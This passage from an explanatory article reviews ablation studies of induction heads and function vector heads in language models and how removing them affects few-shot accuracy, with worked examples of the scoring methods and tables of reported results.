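# Removing induction heads from pretrained language models: the effect on few-shot accuracy

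## Induction heads, function vector heads and how they are removed

Induction heads are components of transformer language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described them in very small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A few months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) hypothesized in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to predict tokens more accurately when it has more of the preceding text.

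Few-shot learning, the form of in-context learning that has drawn the most interest, is doing a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Several groups have tested whether it depends on induction heads by disabling those heads in trained models and counting how many questions the models still answer correctly. The groups disagree about the result, and much of the disagreement involves another set of heads, called function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task and are found with a different test.

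### A few-shot prompt and what counts as success

A few-shot prompt is a list of solved examples followed by an unsolved one. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) write each example as a question and an answer. A short prompt for their country-capital task could be "Q: France A: Paris Q: Japan A: Tokyo Q: Peru A:", with line breaks between the parts, and the correct continuation is "Lima". The prompt contains no instruction to name capitals, so the model has to infer the task from the pairs. Most of their other tasks are about as simple, such as giving antonyms, plurals or past tenses, or translating single words from English to French.

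Other experimenters prefer tasks that a model is unlikely to have met in training. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, use sequences of letters with arbitrary labels, meaning answer words that have no connection with the task. A prompt in their style looks like this:

```
X H X H: Foo
Z E W F: Bar
Q A Q A: Foo
F I O E: Bar
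V G V G:
```

The right answer is "Foo", because the last sequence repeats a pair of letters.

Success in both cases means accuracy, the share of new queries that the model answers correctly, but the studies count correct answers differently. Todd and colleagues count an answer as correct if the most probable next token in the model's whole vocabulary is the first token of the right answer. Crosbie and Shutova compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels and take the highest as the model's answer. Guessing therefore scores 50% on a task with two labels and close to zero on the country-capital task, so the same percentage can mean failure in one study and respectable performance in another. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give the model ten examples and a query, and average accuracy over 19 tasks with 100 prompts each.

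The examples in the prompt greatly improve accuracy. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on queries it answers correctly after ten good examples. Without any examples, its accuracy on those queries averaged 5.5% over six tasks. With the answers shuffled among the examples, it averaged 39.1%. Even examples with wrong answers evidently help, presumably because they still show the format and the kind of word wanted.

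An older measure, the token-loss difference, does not involve a particular task. Olsson and colleagues compare a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th, where loss is the penalty for giving the actual token a low probability. Papers use "in-context learning" for both this measure and few-shot accuracy, which has caused some confusion.

### What an attention head reads and writes

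A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in the text. The vector starts out representing the token alone, and each layer then adds to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. The layers of an ordinary language model contain attention heads and an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. Only the attention heads move information from one token to another.

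At a given token, a head first computes a "query" from that token's vector and a "key" from the vector of each token up to and including it. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head gives to the token with that key. A normalising function, the softmax, turns the matches into attention weights that are positive and sum to one. The head also computes a "value" from each of those tokens, averages the values using the attention weights, and adds a transformed version of the average to the current token's vector. In symbols, the head's output at token $i$ is

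$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the model learned in training.

Elhage and colleagues draw two lessons from this formulation, and the removal experiments rely on both. First, where a head gets its information (the weights $A$) is separable from what it does with that information (the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$), so a head's attention pattern alone does not reveal its output. Second, the heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so an experimenter can remove one head's term from the sum without changing the others. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads. Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, so removing "1% of the heads" means removing about ten.

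### The induction mechanism

Suppose a text contains the sequence A B, and A appears again later. In Crosbie and Shutova's example, the text contains "vintage cars" and later a second "vintage". Predicting "cars" next requires two heads in different layers to work together.

The earlier one is a previous-token head. At every token, it attends to the token immediately before and copies that token's identity into the current token's vector. The vector at "cars" then encodes both "cars" and the fact that "vintage" came just before it.

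The induction head sits in a later layer. At the second "vintage", its query represents "vintage". Its keys come from the marks, so each key represents the preceding token, and the query matches the key at "cars". Elhage and colleagues describe this as a shift of the keys by one token. The shift lets the head search for the current word and find the word that followed it earlier. The value at that position represents "cars" itself, and the head's output raises the probability that "cars" comes next.

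A model with a single attention layer cannot do this in the ordinary transformer design. Its attention weights depend on the tokens being compared, and the vector at "cars" contains no information about "vintage" until an earlier head adds it. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of heads that reach the same result by using positions instead. An earlier head copies the position of the first A to the second A, and the induction head then attends to the token after the first A.

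The rule works for any A and B, including in sequences of random tokens, but it can lead to wrong predictions. Olsson and colleagues tracked a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* during the part of training when induction heads form. The model got better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

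It is not obvious that this rule should help with few-shot tasks. Literal copying cannot produce "Lima" from the country-capital prompt, because the word does not occur there. The letter prompt does contain "Foo", but its last token is a colon, which matches the earlier colons followed by "Foo" and those followed by "Bar" equally well. The hypothesis therefore requires a looser version of induction, in which a head looks for contexts similar to the current one and promotes the tokens that followed them, or similar tokens.

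Olsson and colleagues offer some anecdotal support for this looser version. They wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found a head that, at the colon, gave about 65% of its attention to the right positions in earlier lines of the same category. The same head also did plain induction on random tokens.

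### The induction score

Olsson and colleagues formally define an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must make that token more probable (copying). Most of the removal studies rank heads by prefix matching alone, using a measure called the induction score or prefix-matching score.

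Yin and Steinhardt compute it as follows. They draw 50 random tokens and append a second copy of the sequence, so that the token at position $i$ comes back at position $50+i$. With $A_{ij}$ again standing for the attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, they add up for each head

$$A_{51,\,2} + A_{52,\,3} + \dots + A_{100,\,51}$$

The score sums the attention that the head gives, at the second copy of each token, to the token that came right after the first copy. This sum is divided by the total attention, so the score falls between 0 and 1, and the result is averaged over 1,000 random sequences. The tokens are random so that knowledge of which words usually go together cannot produce the pattern.

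The six-token sequence K M T K M T is enough to show the arithmetic. The table below gives made-up attention weights for one head at the second K, M and T. Some cells are empty because a head cannot attend to later tokens.

| Current token | 1: K | 2: M | 3: T | 4: K | 5: M | 6: T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: K | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
| 5: M | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
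| 6: T | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At the second K, the head puts 0.80 of its attention on the M in position 2, the token that followed K last time. At the second M, it puts 0.70 on the T in position 3, and at the second T, it puts 0.60 on the K in position 4. These sum to 2.10. The total attention in each of the three rows is 1, so the score is 2.10 / 3 = 0.70. A pure previous-token head would score zero on this sequence because it would put all its attention on positions 3, 4 and 5 in turn, and none of these is the bold cell in its row.

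Crosbie and Shutova use a slightly different procedure, repeating 50 tokens four times and averaging over five sequences. In Llama-3-8B, they find that about 3% of heads score 0.3 or more and that the highest scores reach 0.98. The scores form a continuum, so in practice "induction head" means a head near the top of a ranking, and the experimenter chooses the cutoff. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that the score is a proxy and that identifying a true induction head would require verifying its mechanism. The proxy can misclassify individual heads. In models of more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a small number of heads with good prefix matching but negative copying scores, which would pass a test of attention alone but are not induction heads under their definition.

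### Function vectors and the FV score

Function vector heads were found through a different experiment. Todd and colleagues ran GPT-J on many prompts for one task, such as naming antonyms, and averaged the model's internal vector at the last token. They then added this average to the corresponding vector while the model processed a word with no examples. GPT-J began to produce antonyms, with 24.3% accuracy when they added the average at the twelfth layer, so something in that vector evidently represented the task.

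They then traced the effect to particular attention heads. For each task, they summed the average outputs of the ten most influential heads in GPT-J and called the sum a function vector. On prompts without examples, adding this vector about a third of the way through the model's layers raised average accuracy over the six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. On prompts with shuffled answers, it raised accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. The vectors also work in ordinary prose. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with the country-capital vector added, it continues with Amsterdam.

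Researchers find the influential heads by scoring each one. Todd and colleagues call this score the average indirect effect. Yin and Steinhardt use the same method but call it the FV score, and a head with a high FV score is an FV head. The calculation has three steps.

1. Run the model on correct prompts for a task $t$ and average the head's output over them. Call the average $\bar a^t$.
2. Take prompts for the same task and shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the pairs no longer show the task. Record the probability of the correct answer to the query.
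3. Run the shuffled prompts again with the head's output replaced by $\bar a^t$, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

For one shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with correct answer $y$, the score is

$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde p) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

and the head's overall FV score is the average over prompts and tasks. Suppose the shuffled examples pair France with Tokyo and Japan with Paris, and the model then gives "Lima" a probability of 0.10 as the answer for Peru. With the head's average output from correct prompts put in place, the probability rises to 0.14. The head scores 0.04 on this prompt. If it averages 0.04 on country-capital prompts and 0.02 on antonyms, its FV score over the two tasks is 0.03.

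Effects measured in real models are no larger than these. The highest average effect of any single head was about 0.053 in GPT-J and about 0.047 in Llama 2 7B. The large effects come from adding several heads together.

The two scores measure different things, even though a study may rank heads by both and remove the top few percent of each list. The induction score measures an attention pattern on random tokens, without any task. It does not measure what the head writes or whether the rest of the model uses it. The FV score measures a head's causal effect on tasks. It shows that the head's output can change the answer, but not which tokens the head attended to or how it computed that output. A head can score high on both. Of the ten heads with the largest effects in GPT-J, three also had high induction scores (0.49, 0.56 and 0.31). Several others attended to the answers of the examples in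 a few-shot prompt, as an induction head might, but did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

The difference also makes a removal experiment an uneven comparison between the two groups. FV heads are chosen because their output improves answers on few-shot tasks, which is close to what the experiment measures, while induction heads are chosen using a test that contains no tasks. For that reason alone, we should expect removing FV heads to reduce few-shot accuracy to some extent. In their removal experiments, Yin and Steinhardt guard against the crudest form of this problem by computing FV scores on 26 tasks and measuring accuracy on 19 others.

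### Switching a head off

Ablation means disabling a component while the model runs, to see what depends on it. Experimenters leave the model's weights unchanged and alter only the component's output, which they can do in several ways.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, so the head adds nothing to the residual stream. This can also change which tokens later heads attend to. To prevent this, Olsson and colleagues ran each text through the model twice in their main experiments. They recorded all the attention weights in the first run, then set the chosen head's output to zero in the second run and made the model reuse the recorded weights.

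Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This is meant to erase the information the head contributed about the current prompt while still giving later layers input similar to what they normally receive, which zeros may not be. Yin and Steinhardt average over prompts for their few-shot tasks, while Crosbie and Shutova average over 500 long passages that they assembled from sentences of written and spoken English and that contain no few-shot tasks.

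Attention knockout is narrower because it stops a head from attending to chosen tokens but leaves the rest of the head working. The experimenter sets the match score between the current token and the blocked one to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that attention weight zero and scales up the others. In the six-token example, stopping the second T from attending to position 4 removes the weight of 0.60, and the remaining weights grow from 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.25, 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.25. Crosbie and Shutova use knockout to stop induction heads from attending to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. If this does as much harm as removing the heads, the heads probably mattered because of their induction pattern.

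Removing any ten heads may hurt a model, so a fall in accuracy needs to be compared with a random-head control, in which the experimenter removes the same number of heads, chosen at random, and measures accuracy again. Crosbie and Shutova also choose the random heads from the same layers as the induction heads, because heads in some layers may matter more than heads in others, whatever their function. If three of the induction heads they removed were in layer 24, for example, they draw three random heads from layer 24 for the control.

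Even with a good control, an ablation measures only what a model loses when a head is removed and everything else stays in place. Olsson and colleagues point out that if two heads do similar work, removing one may have little effect, which hides its importance. They also warn that in models with MLP layers, an ablation can overstate a head's importance, because removing the head can disrupt later computations in which it had no meaningful role.

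Crosbie and Shutova report that removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores can lower accuracy on letter-pattern tasks almost to chance, a much larger drop than removing random heads causes. They conclude that induction heads are essential to few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt report that in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function vector (FV) heads lowers accuracy about as little as removing random heads does. They conclude that few-shot accuracy depends primarily on the FV heads.

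## The first removal studies: small models and OPT-66B

The experiments behind these two conclusions date from 2024 and 2025, but two teams had already removed attention heads on a large scale in 2022. In March, Olsson and colleagues reported removing induction heads from very small models, though they didn't measure few-shot accuracy. In December, a team mostly from Amazon reported measuring few-shot accuracy while removing most of the heads from a 66-billion-parameter model, without singling out the induction heads.

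### Knocking out single heads in small models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly early on, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same window. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the actual token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. However, both changes could have had another cause, because a model might have been learning at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would let induction heads and other useful mechanisms form together. Removing the heads was a more direct test, and the team considered it by far their strongest evidence for the models it covered.

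The researchers tested twelve models with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer. Six had only attention layers, and six also had MLP layers. The researchers removed one head at a time and measured the loss on 10,000 passages of 512 tokens, putting each head back before removing the next. They repeated this at many points in training, for more than 50,000 removals in all.

As described earlier, they recorded the attention weights of the intact model and made the damaged model reuse them. In an attention-only model, this makes the effect of a removal easy to interpret. Once the attention weights are fixed, each head only multiplies and adds, so the model's output is a sum of separate terms, apart from a final rescaling. For a two-layer model, the scores for the possible next tokens are

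$$\text{scores} = D + \sum_a T_a + \sum_b T_b + \sum_{a,b} T_{ab}$$

where $D$ comes from the current token alone, $T_a$ from first-layer head $a$, $T_b$ from second-layer head $b$, and $T_{ab}$ from information that passes through $a$ and then $b$. Removing head $b$ subtracts $T_b$ and every $T_{ab}$ that includes it, and changes nothing else. Since $D$ contains no information about earlier text, any in-context learning must come from the heads, and removing a head measures its contribution almost exactly.

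Freezing the attention weights also affects which heads look important. An induction head with frozen weights still attends to the right place after the experimenter removes the previous-token head it relies on. The method therefore attributes the damage to the induction head, which does the copying, and we should expect it to understate the importance of the previous-token head, which makes the match possible.

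In the attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the abrupt improvement until the end of training. The team also compared losses token by token and found that removing an induction head partly reversed the changes that had occurred during that improvement. Results were similar in the models with MLP layers, with some exceptions. In the six-layer model, for example, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference, and the team could not explain why.

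A replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests roughly how much of the damage came from losing induction itself. In a comment published with the paper, Scherlis described experiments on two-layer attention-only models in which an induction head could attend only to the first token of the text and to exact induction matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference caused by removing the head, and adding matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%. These rules therefore did not capture about a quarter of the head's contribution.

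Removing most of the other heads appeared to *increase* in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues trace this to their measure, which is the difference between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. A model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language or from the earlier text. If removing a head damages that general knowledge, the model can partly compensate by using the earlier text, particularly late in a passage. Suppose the loss is 4.0 at the 50th token and 3.6 at the 500th, and removing a head raises these to 4.3 and 3.8. The difference grows from 0.4 to 0.5 even though the model predicts both tokens less well.

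### MLP layers and larger models

Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models. For small models with MLP layers, they were confident that the heads contribute, but called the evidence that the heads are the main mechanism only suggestive. An MLP can combine the outputs of several heads nonlinearly, so in-context learning can't be divided into a separate contribution from each head. Removing a single head can therefore overstate or hide its importance.

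The team did not run these experiments on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, because they required too much computation. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each removal takes longer to evaluate. They estimated that the computation for a full set of removals grows as $N^{1.33}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needs about 21 times as much. For large models they relied mainly on similarities with the small ones, such as the abrupt improvement early in training. They acknowledged that larger models have room for other kinds of heads that combine information across layers, and that above some size these might together account for more in-context learning than induction heads do.

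None of these removal experiments measured few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues used the token-loss difference because it does not require choosing tasks, and accepted that it does not isolate any particular ability. It is probably a poor stand-in for few-shot accuracy, since it is about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. For few-shot tasks, they only gave examples of what individual heads do in the larger model, such as the head that matched lines by category, and they did not remove those heads.

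### Pruning OPT-66B

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied the question in a much larger model, OPT-66B, which Meta had released as an open counterpart to GPT-3. OPT-66B has 64 layers with 72 attention heads each, or 4,608 heads in total. They posted the paper on 18 December 2022 and published it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2023.

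The OPT-66B study tested whether the model needs all of its parts for in-context learning by removing the least important parts first and finding the point at which accuracy fell. This is nearly the reverse of removing a suspected mechanism to see whether the model can still do the task without it.

For the 64 MLP layers, which the paper calls feed-forward networks, they measured importance directly by removing one layer at a time and recording the change in accuracy. Doing the same for 4,608 heads would have taken too much computation, so they estimated each head's importance with the formula

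$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\,a_h^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_h}\right|$$

where $a_h$ is the head's output, $L$ is the model's loss on the correct answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the prompts for a task. The derivative gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the output changes. Multiplying it by the output itself gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the output went to zero.

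Suppose a head's output has two numbers, 2 and −1, and the corresponding derivatives are −0.03 and −0.01. Multiplying each number by its derivative and adding the results gives 2 × (−0.03) + (−1) × (−0.01) = −0.05, so removing the head should raise the loss by about 0.05, and the head scores 0.05 on this prompt. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a head whose removal would *lower* the loss by 0.05 gets the same score, so a head that the study calls "important" may be helping or hurting. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores of all heads.

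The 14 tasks were standard benchmarks of science questions, commonsense reasoning and language understanding, including ARC, HellaSwag and eight tests from the SuperGLUE collection. Bansal and colleagues measured the model's accuracy with zero, one and five randomly chosen examples. For each task and number of examples, they ranked the heads, set the outputs of the lowest 10% (about 460 heads) to zero, measured accuracy again, and went on to the next 10%. They did not freeze the attention weights or recompute the ranking between steps. They note that such a simple procedure tends to underestimate how much of a model one can remove.

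Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. On two of the tasks, accuracy without examples even rose at that point. The team also tried a single ranking that averaged head importance over all the tasks, which gave these average accuracies:

| Heads removed | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| 20% | 57% | 57% | 58% |
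| 40% | 57% | 57% | 58% |
| 60% | 56% | 56% | 57% |
| 70% | 53% | 50% | 53% |

With this shared ranking, removing 70% of the heads lowers accuracy by four to seven points, which is no longer negligible. In the first row, the intact model scores 57% without examples and 59% with five, so its ICL benefit (few-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy) is only about two points. A model that ignored its examples could still score about 57%. These benchmarks mostly test what the model already knows, so stable accuracy on them does not establish that the model can still learn from examples. With 70% of the heads removed, the model scores 53% both with five examples and with none, so on average the small benefit has disappeared.

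Bansal and colleagues use "in-context learning" for prompts both with and without examples, so their claim that it stays nearly intact covers both. They also report that about 20% of MLP layers can be removed with little loss. This holds for prompts without examples, where removing 20% under the shared ranking lowers accuracy by one point. The same removal lowers accuracy by three points with five examples and by nine points with one, and they report that accuracy on few-shot prompts starts to decline sharply at 10%.

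The rankings also overlapped between tasks. Correlations between the five-shot rankings for different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. In prompts without examples, 71% of the heads in the top 30% for ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, were also in the top 30% for COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning. About 30% would be expected by chance. Bansal and colleagues concluded that a common set of heads is responsible for in-context learning across tasks.

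It is less clear that these heads do much to help the model use examples. For the same task, the head rankings with one and five examples had an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.37 for the rankings with zero and five examples, so a head's importance depended only slightly on whether the prompt contained any examples. Many of the shared heads may be ones the model needs to read a question and choose an answer.

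The team interpreted its results more in terms of training than mechanism. In Amazon Science's *Do large language models really need all those layers*, a summary for general readers, they argue that OPT-66B and probably other prominent models are undertrained, citing how few of their parts seem to matter.

### Looking for induction heads in OPT-66B

In a separate analysis, Bansal and colleagues scored every head on the two behaviours that define an induction head. For prefix matching, they computed an induction score much like those described earlier, using 100 random sequences of 25 to 223 tokens, each repeated four times. For copying, they passed random tokens directly through each head and found the token it attended to most. A head scored high if its output favoured that token over the others available. They excluded the most and least common 4% of the vocabulary to limit the influence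 of memorised text.

A small group of heads had high prefix-matching scores, all in layer 31 or later. More heads had high copying scores, and most of these were in layer 41 or later. Only a few heads scored high on both measures, and the team regarded these as plausible induction heads. Olsson and colleagues, by contrast, found that most induction heads in their 24-layer and 40-layer models formed in the first half of the network.

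The heads with the highest importance scores were mostly in the middle layers, and a visual comparison showed some overlap with the induction heads. To measure the overlap, Bansal and colleagues summed the prefix-matching scores of all heads and called the sum the model's total capacity for prefix matching. They then removed heads from least to most important and tracked how much of the total remained.

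Suppose a model has ten heads, two with prefix-matching scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and eight with scores of 0.05, for a total of 1.8. Removing four heads at random would lower the total by 40% on average. If the two high-scoring heads are also among the important ones, removing the four least important heads lowers the total by only 0.2, or 11%. A slow early decline therefore means that unimportant heads tend to have low prefix-matching scores.

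In OPT-66B, much of the prefix-matching capacity remained after the team had removed 20% of the heads, and it declined steeply only after 40%. The heads important for few-shot prompts generally had higher prefix-matching scores than those important for prompts without examples, which is the study's most relevant hint that induction helps the model use examples. Copying capacity fell quickly and steadily from the start, so even unimportant heads can copy to some extent. Early removals reduced prefix-matching capacity less on HellaSwag and ReCoRD than on OpenBookQA, and the team inferred that some tasks rely on induction heads more than others.

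Bansal and colleagues took the overlap as support for the idea that induction heads do more than literal copying. But the overlap is much weaker evidence than a drop in accuracy after removing those heads would be. A head can match prefixes on random tokens and matter on a benchmark question for an unrelated reason. Depth could also produce some of the overlap. If heads in the earliest layers tend to score low on both importance and prefix matching, the two rankings will agree to some extent even if induction plays no part in the tasks. In their limitations section, the researchers write, "We do not claim a causal link".

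The pruning results also leave open whether the tasks need induction. Between 40% and 60% of heads removed, the model lost prefix-matching capacity quickly, while average five-shot accuracy under the same ranking fell only from 58% to 57%. But this capacity is summed across heads, so the loss could have come from hundreds of heads with low prefix-matching scores while the strongest induction heads stayed in place.

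A direct test would have removed the heads with the highest induction scores, perhaps the top 1% (46 heads), and compared five-shot accuracy with that after removing the same number of random heads. It would also have needed tasks on which examples change accuracy by more than two points. Crosbie and Shutova ran an experiment of this kind on Llama-3-8B in 2024, and Yin and Steinhardt published a comparison in 2025 that included function vector heads.

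## The case that few-shot learning depends on induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova ran the direct test, which had not been run on OPT-66B, on two newer open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They released the work in 2024 and published it in a conference collection of the Association for Computational Linguistics in April 2025.

Besides the comparison with random heads, two findings support the argument that few-shot learning depends on induction heads. Removing these heads tends to reduce few-shot accuracy more when the examples in the prompt are the model's only source for the answer. Most of the loss also occurs when the heads stay in place but can't attend in the induction pattern.

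### Choosing and removing the heads

In Llama-3-8B, the top 1% of heads is ten heads and the top 3% is 31. InternLM2-20B has 2,304 heads (48 layers of 48), so the same percentages give about 23 and 69. Crosbie and Shutova chose InternLM2-20B because it is very good at finding a single fact in a long text, which resembles what induction heads do.

Crosbie and Shutova ranked heads by induction score and ignored copying scores, because Bansal and colleagues had found that even unimportant heads can copy. In Llama-3-8B, the five highest-scoring heads are spread across layers 2, 8, 15 and 16. Crosbie and Shutova list their reliance on this proxy as a limitation, and add that induction heads may form differently under grouped-query attention, where several heads share the same keys and values. The top-scoring heads may also have other functions, and Yin and Steinhardt later found that induction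 scores and FV scores are correlated.

The main results come from mean ablation with the layer-matched random control described earlier. Zero ablation, which was tried first, gave similar results. Each test was repeated with three selections of examples, and the control also used three random draws of heads, for a total of nine control runs.

### Letter and word patterns

The main tests use patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Repetition is the X H X H task shown earlier, and the other two letter tasks use the same labels. Recursion uses a letter followed by three copies of another (V D D D), and centre-embedding uses five letters that read the same forwards and backwards (X B V B X). Without examples, both models score about 50% on these tasks, which is chance level.

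The word tasks require the model to recognise categories. In one, a fruit followed by an animal ("grape shark") is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession ("couch soldier") is "Bar". The other pairs vegetables with vehicles and body parts with instruments. Crosbie and Shutova designed these binary versions so that literal copying could not solve them. If the query was "mango shark", for instance, the examples could not include "mango monkey". A harder, four-way version adds the labels "Mur" and "Res" and mixes the categories, so a fruit can also precede a profession. The model then needs both words to determine the label, whereas either word is enough in the binary version.

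These are the accuracies for Llama-3-8B, in percent:

| Task | Examples | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 10 | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion | 10 | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding | 10 | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Fruit/furniture, binary | 5 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 82.1 | 51.6 | 78.8 |
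| Fruit/furniture, binary | 10 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Vegetable/body part, binary | 10 | 99.4 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 67.2 | 97.7 |
| Fruit/furniture, four-way | 20 | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

Removing ten induction heads lowers accuracy on Repetition by 31.6 points, while removing ten random heads lowers it by 5.4. Removing 31 induction heads brings accuracy on all three letter tasks to within three points of chance, while removing 31 random heads leaves it between 71% and 85%. A gap this large is hard to attribute to general damage, particularly since the random heads come from the same layers.

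On centre-embedding, going from five examples to ten raises the intact model's accuracy from 58.8% to 80.4%. With 1% of heads removed at random, accuracy still rises, from 57.2% to 74.6%. With the top induction heads removed, it falls slightly, from 54.9% to 53.0%. We would expect the extra examples not to help if the model needed these heads to learn the pattern.

The binary word tasks are the main exception. With ten examples, removing 1% of heads lowers accuracy by only 3.2 points on one task and 4.5 on the other. The damaged model still benefits from extra examples, scoring 72.1% on the fruit and furniture task with five and 96.2% with ten. One likely reason is that the task is easy enough for the remaining heads, since the model can use either word and has several examples of each class. Removing 3% of heads lowers accuracy by about 30 points on both tasks, so heads further down the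 ranking seem to matter too, but the model still scores 67% to 69%, well above chance.

In InternLM2-20B the same removals do less harm. Removing the top 1% lowers ten-shot accuracy on Repetition from 88.1% to 73.4%, about half the drop in Llama-3-8B, while removing random heads lowers it by 1.2 points. Ten-shot accuracy on the vegetable and body-part task falls only from 99.0% to 98.1%. Removing 3% lowers Repetition accuracy only slightly further, to 72.5%, but has a larger effect on the four-way fruit and furniture task, where chance is 25%. Accuracy there falls from 77.3% in the intact model to 67.9% with 1% removed and 41.3% with 3% removed.

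We think these results establish that the top-scoring heads matter a great deal for learning simple patterns from a prompt. They do not establish that removing 1% of heads abolishes this kind of learning in general. In Llama-3-8B, the removal nearly abolishes it on Repetition and centre-embedding, but in InternLM2-20B, accuracy stays at 60% or higher on all the letter tasks.

### Language tasks and the ICL benefit

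Crosbie and Shutova also tested the models on seven standard language tasks with two possible answers each. In five of them, the model judges whether a snippet of a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a sentence expresses an opinion (SUBJ), whether a comment is hate speech (ETHOS), whether one text follows from another (RTE) or whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WIC). In the other two, it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) or identifies what a pronoun refers to (WSC).

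For these tasks the researchers focused on the ICL benefit, here the gain in accuracy from ten examples. If $B$ is the benefit in the intact model and $B'$ the benefit after removal, the reported effect is

$$\frac{B' - B}{B}$$

On SUBJ, the intact Llama-3-8B scores 52.6% without examples and 74.7% with ten, a benefit of 22.1 points. With the top 1% of induction heads removed, it scores 52.7% and 60.7%, a benefit of 8.0 points, which is a 63.8% reduction. Removing random heads instead reduces the benefit by 11.8%.

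For SST-2 the reported reduction is much larger, at 113%, but it reflects a much smaller change in accuracy. The intact model scores 92.4% without examples and 94.6% with ten, so the benefit is only 2.2 points. Removal lowers ten-shot accuracy by 2.1 points, to 92.5%, and happens to raise zero-shot accuracy by 0.4 points, to 92.8%. The benefit therefore falls by more than 100%, from 2.2 points to −0.3.

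It is therefore easier to see what happened if we give the benefits in points. These are our calculations from the accuracies that Crosbie and Shutova report for Llama-3-8B:

| Task | Intact | 1% induction removed | 1% random removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 22.1 | 8.0 | 19.5 |
| WIC | 10.2 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| ETHOS | 10.2 | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| RTE | 8.3 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| SST-2 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| BoolQ | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.2 |

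The table leaves out WSC because examples did not help Llama-3-8B on it. SUBJ gives the best support for the importance of induction heads, and RTE and WIC give some. ETHOS does not, because examples improve accuracy by about ten points with or without those heads. The BoolQ row shows a weakness of the measure. Removing random heads nearly triples the measured benefit of examples, but only because it lowers zero-shot accuracy (by 5.9 points) more than ten-shot accuracy (by 2.5 points).

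Crosbie and Shutova write that removal brings few-shot accuracy close to zero-shot accuracy. That describes SST-2 well, though the two accuracies were already close before removal. On SUBJ, ten examples still add eight points after the top 1% of heads is removed, and the description does not apply to ETHOS at all. The results better support the weaker claim that removing induction heads usually hurts accuracy with examples more than accuracy without them. They found the same tendency in InternLM2-20B, where the benefit of examples on SUBJ falls from 20.3 points to 11.9.

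### Arbitrary labels

The model can label many SST-2 reviews correctly just because it has already learned what "positive" means. Crosbie and Shutova removed this help by replacing the labels in the language tasks with "Foo" and "Bar", so the model has to learn from the examples which label goes with which kind of text.

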